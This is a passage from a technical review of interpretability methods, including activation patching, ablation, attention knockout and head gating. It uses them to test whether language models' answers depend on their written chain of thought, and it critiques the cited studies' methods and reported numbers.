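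Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position, including connections between positions. They tested it on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model has to complete with a later year. The resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than circuits that ignored position, and matched the full model's performance about as well.

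Every prompt in that task has the same length. For other tasks, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up the scores within each span and average the totals over prompts. A similar scheme for written arithmetic could label the numbers in the question, each intermediate result, the last line and the answer prefix.

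This would let researchers combine chains of thought of different lengths. However, the spans have to appear in the same order in every prompt, and a model may skip a step in one chain of thought and check its result twice in another. Adding scores within a long span can also bring back the cancellation that the method was meant to remove. Labels do not help researchers compare runs with and without reasoning, because a span of reasoning has no counterpart in a run that contains none.

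A simpler way to handle runs of unequal length is to compare them at a single position that both have. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, did this at the last token of the prompt in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a residual stream vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Copying some of these features from the chain-of-thought condition into the plain one raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in Pythia-70M.

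The result gives little evidence about how a model uses reasoning it has written, because Chen and colleagues took the activations before the model had written anything. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples followed by a new problem. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, so features with the same number may not mean the same thing in both. The method does not identify heads, because it swaps parts of the residual stream in an early layer.

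### From many reasoning tokens to one answer position

Dura and colleagues compare runs with and without written reasoning to identify heads. Their method, sequential activation patching, takes a head's output at each reasoning token in turn and puts it into the same head at the answer position of a run without reasoning. Many source positions share one target, so the runs no longer need to have the same length.

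The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model with 24 layers of 14 heads each, using 32 problems from SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems. Each prompt began with one solved problem of the same type. In the clean run, this example included written steps, and the model wrote its own steps before answering. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer. Both runs used the phrase "The answer is", so the researchers could find the answer position in each. The model solved 21 of the 32 problems with written reasoning and 10 without it.

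Each combination of reasoning token and head needed its own forward pass. Testing all the heads for one token took about 30 seconds on a single GPU, so a 200-token chain of thought would take about 100 minutes. The gradient estimate could be used here too, but it is least reliable when the difference between activations is large, and activations from reasoning tokens may differ greatly from those at the answer position.

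Results for individual tokens were noisy, so Dura and colleagues grouped the tokens by part of speech (such as verbs, plural nouns, numbers and punctuation) and averaged each head's results within each group. They chose this grouping for convenience and acknowledge that another could produce a different ranking of heads. Parts of speech seem a poor fit for arithmetic, because a number copied from the question falls in the same group as a newly calculated result.

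They used two measures. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full set of next-token probabilities in the patched run with those in the clean run. It is zero when the two are identical and at most about 0.693. The margin recovery ratio concerns the correct answer. Its margin is the logit of the correct token minus the highest logit of any other token, and the ratio has the same form as the restored fraction above:

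margin recovery ratio = (margin patched − margin without reasoning) / (margin with reasoning − margin without reasoning)

A value of 1 means that the patch reproduces the margin of the run with reasoning, 0 means that it leaves the margin unchanged, and a negative value means that it moves the margin the wrong way. Both measures use only the first token of the answer, which in Qwen2.5 is a single digit, so a patch can score well by favouring the right first digit of a wrong number. A patch also scores better on the divergence for being similar to the run with reasoning, even on the 11 problems that the model got wrong in that run.

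Patching one head at a time produced no meaningful shift towards the run with reasoning. The researchers infer from this that the relevant information is spread over many heads. That is plausible, but single patches would also fail if a head's output from the middle of a sentence were of little use at the answer position.

They then patched several heads together in a single run for each problem. To choose the heads, they took the three best from each part-of-speech group and merged the lists. If a head appeared in several groups, they kept it only in the group where it had performed best. This left an average of about 12 heads per problem, out of 336.

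They also ran two controls. In one, the activations came from the reasoning for a different, randomly chosen problem. In the other, they replaced the heads' outputs with random numbers, ranked the heads by how much this happened to help, and patched the highest-ranked ones at the same time.

| Patch | Average divergence (lower is closer) | Average margin recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0 |
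| Reasoning for the same problem | 0.2415 | 0.1780 |
| Reasoning for another problem | 0.2594 | 0.0962 |
| Random activations | 0.4018 | −0.0032 |

Joint patching worked, but it recovered less than a fifth of the margin on average. Results ranged from about 0.93 on one multiplication problem to −0.31 on one addition problem.

The most informative part of the experiment is the cross-question control, in which reasoning for another problem achieved 88% of the reduction in divergence and 54% of the margin recovery. So most of the shift in the model's predictions did not depend on the content of the reasoning for the original problem. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable signals that support reasoning in general.

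If that is right, reasoning about cookies can help the model solve a problem about floor tiles without containing the answer. When such a patch raises the score of the correct answer, the information about that answer has to come directly from the question in the patched run. The patch would then be helping the model use the question better. Another possible explanation is that many answers share a first digit, so a patch that carries a 1 from one problem will help with any other whose answer begins with 1.

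The random control is weaker than it looks. Dura and colleagues tried one random activation for each head, but with real reasoning each head had a chance to do well in every part-of-speech group. The extra attempts could explain some of the difference, particularly since the team chose and evaluated the heads on the same problem. Random numbers may also be unlike anything a head normally produces, so real activations from text without reasoning would make a fairer comparison.

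The selection was fairly consistent. Across the 32 problems, the searches that used real reasoning chose between 89 and 99 different heads, compared with 175 to 186 for the searches with random activations. One head in layer 14 was selected for 21 to 26 of the problems, depending on the search. Between 70% and 76% of the heads chosen with real reasoning were in the middle third of the model.

### What happened when the selected heads were set to zero

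A successful patch shows that activations are sufficient to shift the answer, as Dura and colleagues note, but not that the model needs those heads. They therefore set the selected heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on three versions of the task: a bare equation such as "28.0 − 15.0 =", the word problem without reasoning, and the word problem with reasoning. The table gives the results for each way of choosing heads, with the measure used to rank the heads.

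| Heads set to zero | Equation | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.38% | 31.25% | 65.63% |
| Same problem, divergence | 9.38% | 12.50% | 0.00% |
| Same problem, margin | 9.38% | 9.38% | 6.25% |
| Another problem, divergence | 6.25% | 6.25% | 9.38% |
| Another problem, margin | 18.75% | 12.50% | 6.25% |
| Random activations, divergence | 18.75% | 6.25% | 12.50% |
| Random activations, margin | 6.25% | 12.50% | 28.12% |
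| Heads picked at random | 34.38% | 15.63% | 37.50% |

With written reasoning, zeroing the heads from the main search reduced accuracy from 65.63% to 0%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.50%. The model solved 0 problems in the first case and 12 in the second, a large difference even in such a small sample.

The results in the other columns are less clear. Each problem is worth about three percentage points, so without reasoning, choosing heads by the main search did more damage than choosing them at random by only one or two problems. On bare equations, the main search did far more damage than random choice, but so did selecting heads for their response to random activations. Dura and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and the limit of three heads per group. They also suggest that ranking heads by their response to noise picks out heads sensitive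 to any disturbance, and the main search may have selected some of its heads for the same reason.

The selected heads are not specialised for reading written reasoning, since the intervention hurt performance on bare equations, which contain none. The model's outputs after the intervention also suggest this. On a problem about tiling a floor, it repeated "2 feet * 12 feet = 24 feet" and never reached an answer. On a problem about planks of wood, it used the number 24 and the six friends from the solved example. Given the equation 28.0 − 15.0, it answered 28.0.

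Dura and colleagues zeroed the heads at every token of the written reasoning and at the answer, so the model may have scored 0% only because it could no longer write usable reasoning. To test whether these heads help the model take its answer from finished reasoning, researchers would have to let it write the reasoning normally and then zero the heads only at the answer position.

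## Testing candidates by removing heads and blocking attention

Dura and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. That is the simplest form of ablation, but zero is not a neutral value, because later layers learned during training to work with whatever the head normally writes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, separates a head's output on an input x into two parts:

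head output = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is its output on input x minus that average. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with μ, so it removes only δ(x). Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another input, μ + δ(x′).

### What to put in place of a head's output

Zeroing a head can ruin the model's output even when the head carries no information about the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* gives an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds the same large value, say 100, to the residual stream on every input. Later components depend on the 100, which zeroing removes and mean ablation leaves in place. Mean-ablating the first layer of the paper's own small model raised the error only from 0.0001 to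 0.0002, so the outputs of that layer's heads hardly depended on the input.

Zeroing a head that is irrelevant to a task can still hurt performance, because every component reads from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that later components, including some that may matter for the task, may then receive inputs unlike their usual ones. In its experiments, zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation did to maintain performance.

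The invented heads from the earlier table show how the choice affects a measurement. With A's working in the prompt, the head that follows the question pushes towards 1228 by 1.2 for question A and by −0.9 for question B. The constant head pushes towards it by 0.4 for both questions. The table gives the direct loss of support for 1228 on question A.

| Replacement | Head that follows the question | Constant head |
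|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean over both questions | 1.05 | 0 |
| Output on question B | 2.1 | 0 |

Zero ablation makes the constant head appear to affect the choice between the two answers when it does not. Resampling from question B has the largest effect on the other head because it removes support for 1228 and adds support for 2228.

The results of mean and resample ablation depend on the choice of reference prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete information that varies across those prompts and keep whatever is constant. For example, averaging over many different sums removes the particular numbers but keeps the signal that a number should come next. A shortcut head would look unimportant if the average were taken over prompts with the same question but different reasoning, because the question's numbers would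 be kept.

An average can also be a vector that the head never produces. If a head writes one vector for even answers and the opposite vector for odd ones, its average is close to zero. Resampling avoids this, but each result depends on which other input is used, so researchers need to average over many. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that least harms the model's performance. It makes no replacement at the special token at the start of the text, since heads may attend to that token when nothing else is relevant.

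Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, and performance on arithmetic fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. The two methods can also disagree, as they do for one head in a Gemma model discussed later. *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads, so it used zero ablation for its main tests. It treats a large effect as evidence only that the model depends on the heads under complete removal.

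### Controls

A drop in accuracy after ablation may only reflect general damage to the model. Researchers can check for this by measuring abilities that the heads should not affect. Removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered a measure of general ability by only 1.0%, so the damage was fairly specific to mathematics.

Another control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads. In the same model, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.8. A single random set could be misleading with that much variation, so researchers should try many.

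The random heads should also come from the same layers as the candidates. Early heads feed into all later layers, while late heads write close to the output, so a difference between candidates and unmatched random heads may reflect only their depth. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, matched random components by both layer and kind. In one test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as matched random sets. This apparent concentration in a few components depended heavily on how the effect was scored. When it was scored over the whole sequence instead, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

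A comparison with matched random heads still favors the candidates, because only the candidates were selected for having a large effect. If researchers test hundreds of heads on a few dozen problems, some will score well by luck. Researchers can correct for this by choosing heads on one set of problems and testing them on another. Eftekharizadeh used three sets, one for developing the method, one for settling the remaining choices and one for a single final test.

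Another useful check is to run the whole selection procedure on scrambled data. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in the residual stream to represent which answer a cue had named. In one model, editing the state along this direction had a much larger effect than editing it along a random direction with similar statistics. But a direction fitted with scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the cue had named. The equivalent check for shortcut heads would be to shuffle which answer belongs to which question, select heads using the shuffled data, and then ablate them.

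### Blocking attention

Ablation removes everything a head contributes. Attention knockout removes only what it reads from chosen positions. A head gives each earlier position j a matching score s(j), and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k)), summed over all positions k that the head can read

Setting s(j) to minus infinity makes exp(s(j)) zero, so the head copies nothing from position j. Because this happens before the softmax, the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the question, 0.5 to the reasoning and 0.2 to the answer prefix, blocking the question raises the other two weights to about 0.71 and 0.29, so the head also copies more strongly from the reasoning and the answer prefix.

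Blocking a random span of the same length helps control for this side effect. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, a study of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They blocked attention from the answer position in all 36 layers on 250 yes/no pairs. When the question came after the image, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and blocking the image had no effect. When the question came before the image, blocking the question made almost no difference, while blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Blocking random spans changed accuracy by less than one point.

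The natural way to test written reasoning is to let the model write its reasoning as usual, then have it predict the answer twice, once with the answer position blocked from attending to the question and once with it blocked from attending to the reasoning. The table gives the simplest interpretation of each result.

| Question blocked | Reasoning blocked | Simplest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer survives | Answer changes | The answer comes through the text |
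| Answer changes | Answer survives | The answer comes directly from the question |
| Answer survives | Answer survives | Either source is enough |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model needs both |

These readings can be wrong. Blocking the question at the answer position leaves it visible to every other position, so information about it can still reach the answer through a reasoning position, such as the comma that stored part of the sum. Abhinandan and colleagues note this limitation in their own test, which cuts only the direct connection between question and answer. Blocking the reasoning hides the comma as well as the words, so a changed answer does not establish that the model used the words.

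Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, use this kind of knockout to make models rely more on their reasoning. They first fine-tune a model on examples that include altered reasoning, misleading questions and missing questions. When the model answers, they block attention from the answer tokens to the question in every layer and head. They acknowledge that the vectors at the reasoning positions still contain information from the question, and they count it as part of the reasoning. Under this report's definition, some of it may belong to a direct route.

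Researchers also tried deleting the question before the model answered, so the model had to compute new vectors from the reasoning text alone. Blocking attention gave better accuracy and faithfulness scores than deletion. The extra accuracy may have come from question information stored in the original vectors, which were computed with the question present, but deletion may also have lowered accuracy by leaving the model with an unusual prompt.

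A stricter test keeps the question in the prompt but, once the reasoning text is complete, blocks the reasoning positions from attending to the question. Researchers would then recompute the vectors at those positions and let the model answer. They would have to do the same for the answer prefix, because a token such as "is" in "The answer is" can also relay information from the question. Mismatched prompts also help. Suppose the prompt pairs question A with B's working, and the answer position cannot attend to the question. If the model still answers 1228, that answer must have come through intermediate positions.

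*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) adds a test of whether a single position is sufficient for the answer in models that reason in vectors instead of words. It blocks attention from the answer position to every reasoning position and surrounding marker except one, and varies which one remains. In ordinary written reasoning, this test would show which single position can supply the answer, but it would miss information that the model combines from several positions.

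Blocking attention to the question in every head tests whether a route bypasses the chain of thought, but doesn't identify the heads that form it. To test a shortlist of heads, researchers can block attention to the question in only those heads.

### Causal head gating

Testing heads separately misses effects that depend on which other heads are active. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fit a value for every head at the same time. They multiply each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust the gates to minimise

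loss = −log P(target text | prompt, gates) − λ · Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first term is small when the model gives the target text a high probability. In the second term, σ⁻¹ rises with G and is clipped so that it cannot dominate. This term pushes gates open when λ is positive and shut when λ is negative. If a head matters, the first term outweighs this push. If a head has no effect, its gate moves in the direction set by λ.

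Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ at zero. Starting from that result, they fit the gates again with a positive λ to get G⁺ and with a negative λ to get G⁻. They then sort the heads into three roles by comparing G⁺ and G⁻.

| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
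| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ · (1 − G⁻) | Little change |

The method was applied to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and ablations confirmed the predicted effects. On mathematics, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 25.6% on syntax.

However, the roles were unstable. Across ten fits from different random seeds, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once. No more than 1.3% of heads in any model interfered in all ten fits on any task. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads that can each do a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

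An interfering head makes the target text less likely, whereas a shortcut head bypasses the written reasoning. A shortcut head that correctly computes 264 + 964 makes 1228 more likely, so it is facilitating. An interfering head might favour the wrong format, add noise or copy a number from the wrong line of the working. A head that copies from the working uses the written reasoning, so it can't be a shortcut head.

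The gates also depend on the target text. When the target is a whole worked solution, most of the loss comes from writing the steps, so the gates mainly reflect how heads affect that writing. To look for shortcut heads, researchers could fit gates on the answer alone, using prompts whose question and working lead to different answers. A shortcut head should facilitate the answer that follows from the question and interfere with the one that follows from the working.

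Nam and colleagues have a contrastive version of their method that resembles this proposal. It fits gates to preserve one way of doing a task and disable another. They used it to separate following an instruction from inferring a task from examples. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gates fitted on five other tasks reduced accuracy at forming plurals from 98% to 0% when the model was given an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it was given examples. The method doesn't require matched prompts for individual heads, but it doesn't show what each head computes.

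### Self-repair

A model may give the same answer after a head is ablated because later components compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the hydra effect. Wang and colleagues had earlier described backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the usual heads are removed. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reviews both findings as sources of false negatives, in which a component that normally matters appears not to.

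Researchers can measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. If a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference and zeroing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, later components have made up 1.5, or three quarters of the loss. Path patching prevents this compensation and recovers the full direct effect.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) may show compensation on a larger scale. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a model could succeed either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nested properly. The researchers then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This reduced accuracy on familiar kinds of strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had substantial effects on strings where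 the two rules disagree. The effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. They did not identify such circuits. A simpler possibility is that the model needs no backup to keep counting, because equal attention is enough to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Either way, the small loss on familiar data would have been a poor guide to what the heads did on other inputs.

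The study also found heads that predicted a behavior while interfering with it. These heads attended to brackets in a pattern that matched the nesting rule, and models with them tended to follow that rule. But removing the pattern made the models follow the rule more often.

Self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for an ablated head, limits what ablation can establish about necessity. A large drop in performance suggests that the model needed the head under that form of ablation. If performance doesn't drop, the head may still have carried the answer in the ordinary run. This is especially likely for a shortcut pathway, because the written reasoning usually leads to the same answer. For example, if the heads that compute 264 + 964 from the question are removed, the model can still copy 1228 from the last line of the working.

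When a shortcut head is removed, other heads may take over by reading the answer from the working. Prompts whose question and working imply different answers make this visible. If the question implies 1228 and the working implies 2228, removing the shortcut head should move the answer towards 2228. These prompts do not help when another shortcut head takes over, so researchers also have to remove heads in groups.

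### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention can also make an unimportant component look important. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that changing a representation that normally plays no causal role can activate a dormant pathway and alter the output.

Patching a single direction in the residual stream can make a model appear to use information it ignores. Suppose the stream contains two numbers, x and y. The first, x, is 1 for question A and −1 for question B, but later layers ignore it. The second, y, is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. If researchers patch only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from B's run into A's run, (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). Now y is −1, a value it never takes in normal use, so the answer may change and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the model uses x. Replacing both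 numbers would give (−1, 0) and have no effect.

This illusion affects patches to selected directions, so swapping a head's entire output avoids it. But the swapped output can still combine with the rest of the run in a way that never occurs naturally, and changing the text can also shift a model between routes.

### One reasoning step under several interventions

Kang and colleagues, at Brown University, studied such a shift in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it 256 addition problems, each with two three-digit numbers, and put all the reasoning into one format. For 111 + 435, the reasoning adds 400 to 111 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. It then states the sum and repeats it in a reminder of what to output.

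The first experiment tested whether changing one number would make the next result change to match. For example, changing the second 511 to 611 made the line read 611 + 30, which should give 641. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. Even when it only had to copy the final sum into the next sentence, it copied the edited number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

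Kang and colleagues then let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In 10.0% it added a step that brought the working back to the right answer, and in 13.3% it ignored the faulty working and gave the right answer. An automatic judge found the same four patterns across all 3,072 continuations, with corrections in 66.6%. They caution that even an open correction may be a rationalisation, if the model noticed the error only because it already knew the sum.

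The frequent corrections made them suspect that the edits themselves were changing how the model worked. To test this, they went back to the step 511 + 30 and, instead of editing the text, replaced the vector at the edited number's position in a single layer with one from a run on a different sum. The model mostly followed the change when they made it in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept its original result when they made it earlier or later. Their explanation is that early layers check the number against its context, so replacing the vector after those layers avoids the check, but by the last layers the model has already determined its result.

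Another possible reason for the stronger effect in the middle layers is that the replacement vector there already contains other information from the sum it came from, perhaps including the next result. The patch would then bring in more than the changed number.

Their attention experiment avoids this problem. They changed the number in the text as before, but forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on 20 other sums. The model followed the edit 73.3% of the time with patterns from unedited runs, but only 14.7% of the time with patterns from edited runs, so freezing attention was not enough by itself to produce the increase. The table compares these results with other interventions on the same step.

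| Intervention on 511 + 30 | Results that follow the edit |
|---|---|
| Change the second 511 | 21.1% |
| The same, with attention from other edited runs | 14.7% |
| The same, with attention from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| The same, with a "doubt" direction subtracted at layer 12 | 56.6% |
| Change only the first 511 | 9.4% |
| Change both | 100% |

The doubt direction came from earlier research on what makes models backtrack. Subtracting it made the model follow the edit more often. Kang and colleagues consider this result inconclusive because the doubt direction was not, on average, stronger at edited numbers than at unedited ones.

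The last row matters most for interpreting the first. When only one 511 is changed, the working contradicts itself and the model usually keeps the original result, but when both are changed, it always follows the text. The final answer showed a similar pattern. Changing only the last copy of the sum never altered it, but changing the last two copies did so 99.2% of the time. A test that changed only one copy would have suggested that the model did not use its reasoning.

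Kang and colleagues think that when the copies disagree, the model probably works out the intermediate result from the numbers in the question. If so, this direct route gains influence in response to the edit. It may already have been partly active, since the original and edited results often both had substantial probability in the same run.

Frozen attention from unedited runs generally made the model follow edits more often, but when the model had to copy the final sum, both kinds of frozen attention made it follow them less often. The main experiments also cover only one model and one kind of arithmetic. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, tested with the same text edits, tended to follow them almost always or almost never, depending on the step.

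They found that the changes were spread over many components and differed from sum to sum, and they did not identify a small set of heads responsible for the shift. A search for shortcut heads in edited runs could therefore select heads that matter mainly because the text contains a contradiction. A candidate would be more convincing if it also carried the question's answer when the working was internally consistent, and when attention patterns from unedited runs were kept fixed.

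## Measuring how much of an answer depends on the reasoning tokens

A search for shortcut heads makes most sense where part of the answer bypasses the written reasoning. Several studies interfere with the reasoning as a whole, without testing individual heads, to estimate how much of the answer bypasses it. Their results differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

### The CoT Mediation Index

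Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, propose an index based on activation patching. They run a model on the same question with and without reasoning text, and record the log-probability of a reference answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Then they patch the run with reasoning, one layer at a time, in two ways:

1. They replace the vectors at the reasoning positions with vectors from the run without reasoning. The fall in the answer's log-probability is the reasoning drop.
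2. They do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning, usually eight times, and average the results. This is the control drop.

A drop counts as zero if the log-probability rises. The CoT Mediation Index for that layer is then

index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

and bypass is one minus the index.

Suppose a model gives the answer 1228 a log-probability of −0.2 when the working is intact, −1.4 after the reasoning patch, and −0.6 on average after the control patches. The drops are 1.2 and 0.4, so the index is (1.2 − 0.4)/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.5, and bypass is also 0.5.

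Two floors prevent tiny drops from producing a large index. If the drops add up to less than 0.0001, the index is zero. Otherwise the denominator is at least 0.001, so drops of 0.0004 and 0.0001 give an index of 0.3 instead of 0.6.

Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't measure how strongly the answer depends on the reasoning. Drops of 0.002 and zero give the maximum index of 1, although the answer's probability barely changed. Two drops of 3 give an index of zero, which counts as complete bypass, although the reasoning patch made the answer about 20 times less likely.

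Both prompts begin with the same question, so the vectors at the question positions are identical in the two runs. A control patch at one of these positions changes nothing, which makes the control drop too small and the index too high. The reasoning patch has the usual alignment problem, since it takes each replacement vector from the same token position in a much shorter prompt.

### Scores on three question sets

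Sathyanarayanan and colleagues ran their main comparison on the first 20 questions in their copy of StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. The reasoning consisted of facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied with the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." Because the models did not write this reasoning, a low index here is weak evidence about how a model uses reasoning it wrote itself.

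Two rows in the published results appear to be wrong. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, and both list 32 layers with activity only in layers 29 to 31. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so its row is probably a copying error. The row for Phi-3.5-mini is also doubtful, because it lists activity in layers 33 to 35 of a model with 32 layers. The table below leaves out Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini. Its last column is the mean index divided by the share of layer-question pairs with an index above zero.

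| Model | Mean index | Pairs above zero | Average index in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE | 0.1230 | 27.03% | 0.46 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 8.21% | 0.68 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 1.94% | 0.71 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66% | 0.40 |
| phi-1.5 | 0.0092 | 1.25% | 0.74 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% | 1.00 |
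| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% | – |

The means are low because many values are zero, not because the influence is weak in every layer. For phi-4, only six of 800 pairs are above zero. For Qwen3-8B, the whole mean comes from one layer on one question.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason makes it rely more on its written reasoning, since Phi-4-mini-reasoning has a much higher mean than phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. But the Qwen3 models are also trained to reason, and two of them have the lowest means in the table. Phi-mini-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Its index is above zero in all 32 layers, and the researchers think the routing may spread the use of reasoning over more layers, though they tested only one such model.

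They also tried ten questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and scored a true answer and a popular false one for each. The index was zero in 17 of the 20 cases and never rose above 0.0092, which they call a near-total bypass. However, these prompts contained no reasoning for the answer to bypass, only the sentence "Let's think step by step."

Their GSM8K prompts did contain worked solutions. On 20 problems given to DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model based on GPT-2, the index ranged from zero to 0.868. It averaged about 0.37, far above the same model's 0.0137 on StrategyQA. Five problems scored zero, which the researchers interpreted as pure bypass, where the model finds the answer by internal computation. That is hard to believe, because when given only the question, the model assigned the correct answer a probability of 0.025% or less on each of the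 five. If it could compute those answers internally, it should have given them a much higher probability.

### When the model has already read the text

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low index at one layer may mean that the model read the reasoning at an earlier layer. If heads at the answer position copy 1228 from the reasoning in layer 10, patching the reasoning positions in layer 20 is too late to change the answer, so the index there is zero even though the answer came entirely from the reasoning. Averaging over layers makes this worse, because a model that finishes reading the reasoning by layer 5 of 32 can't have a mean index above about 0.16, however much it relies on what it read.

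Some models show the opposite pattern, which is harder to explain. The index for phi-2 is above zero only in the last three layers, and for phi-1.5 only in layers 21 and 22 of 24. If these models relied on the words, an early patch should hurt too, since it removes the words before later layers can read them. Later layers may recover from an early patch by recomputing the lost information from the question. The reasoning positions would then be storing information about the question, like the comma in the addition example, and the effect would come from a direct route from the question to the answer. It is also possible that the early control patches did as much damage as the early reasoning patches, or that the late patches just disrupted the model. Given these possibilities, a high index does not establish that the answer came through the text.

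Papers that cite the result can omit these cautions. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) says it shows that answers are "often causally independent of CoT content", which is a stronger claim than the measurements support.

Mediation analysis changes the prompt and the reasoning separately instead of patching vectors. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses it to estimate two effects of a hint in the prompt. The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is present but the reasoning stays as it would be without the hint. The indirect effect is the change that comes through the reasoning. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect more often when the researchers measured the fall in the probability of the other options than when they measured the rise in the probability of the hinted option.

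### Opposite results for one model on the same problems

Other studies change the text itself. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to 32, deleted all later steps and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer at once. Their measure of confidence is the margin that Dura and colleagues used, the correct token's lead over its closest rival. The loss is

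loss = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. A loss above 100 means that another token now scores higher than the correct one, and a negative loss means that the margin has grown. To make models comparable, Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by the typical spread of that model's logits. This doesn't change the loss, because the same constant appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

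They used about 100 samples for each of three tasks: choosing the next closing bracket, solving logic puzzles about invented categories (PrOntoQA) and answering GSM8K questions. The table gives the average losses.

| Model | Brackets | Logic puzzles | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

The study's text swaps the Llama and DeepSeek values for the logic puzzles, but both results tables give them as above. Gemma's value for brackets is hard to interpret because the study reports including only samples the model answers correctly, but also reports 0% accuracy for Gemma on that task.

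Gemma's loss of 61.5 on GSM8K suggests that its answers depend heavily on the reasoning. Jia and Mu tested the same model on the same dataset and classified 94.5% of cases as silent bypass, meaning that the model reached the right answer without any sign of having detected the error.

Both results can be correct. Jia and Mu let Gemma continue reasoning after the error, so it could recompute the right number before answering. In the other experiment, the model couldn't do this, and it had also lost every step after the corrupted one. The experiments also measure different outcomes. If the correct answer's margin fell by 61.5%, for example from 4 to 1.54, the correct answer would still be ahead. Ye and colleagues would record a large loss, while a test that only checks the final answer would record no change.

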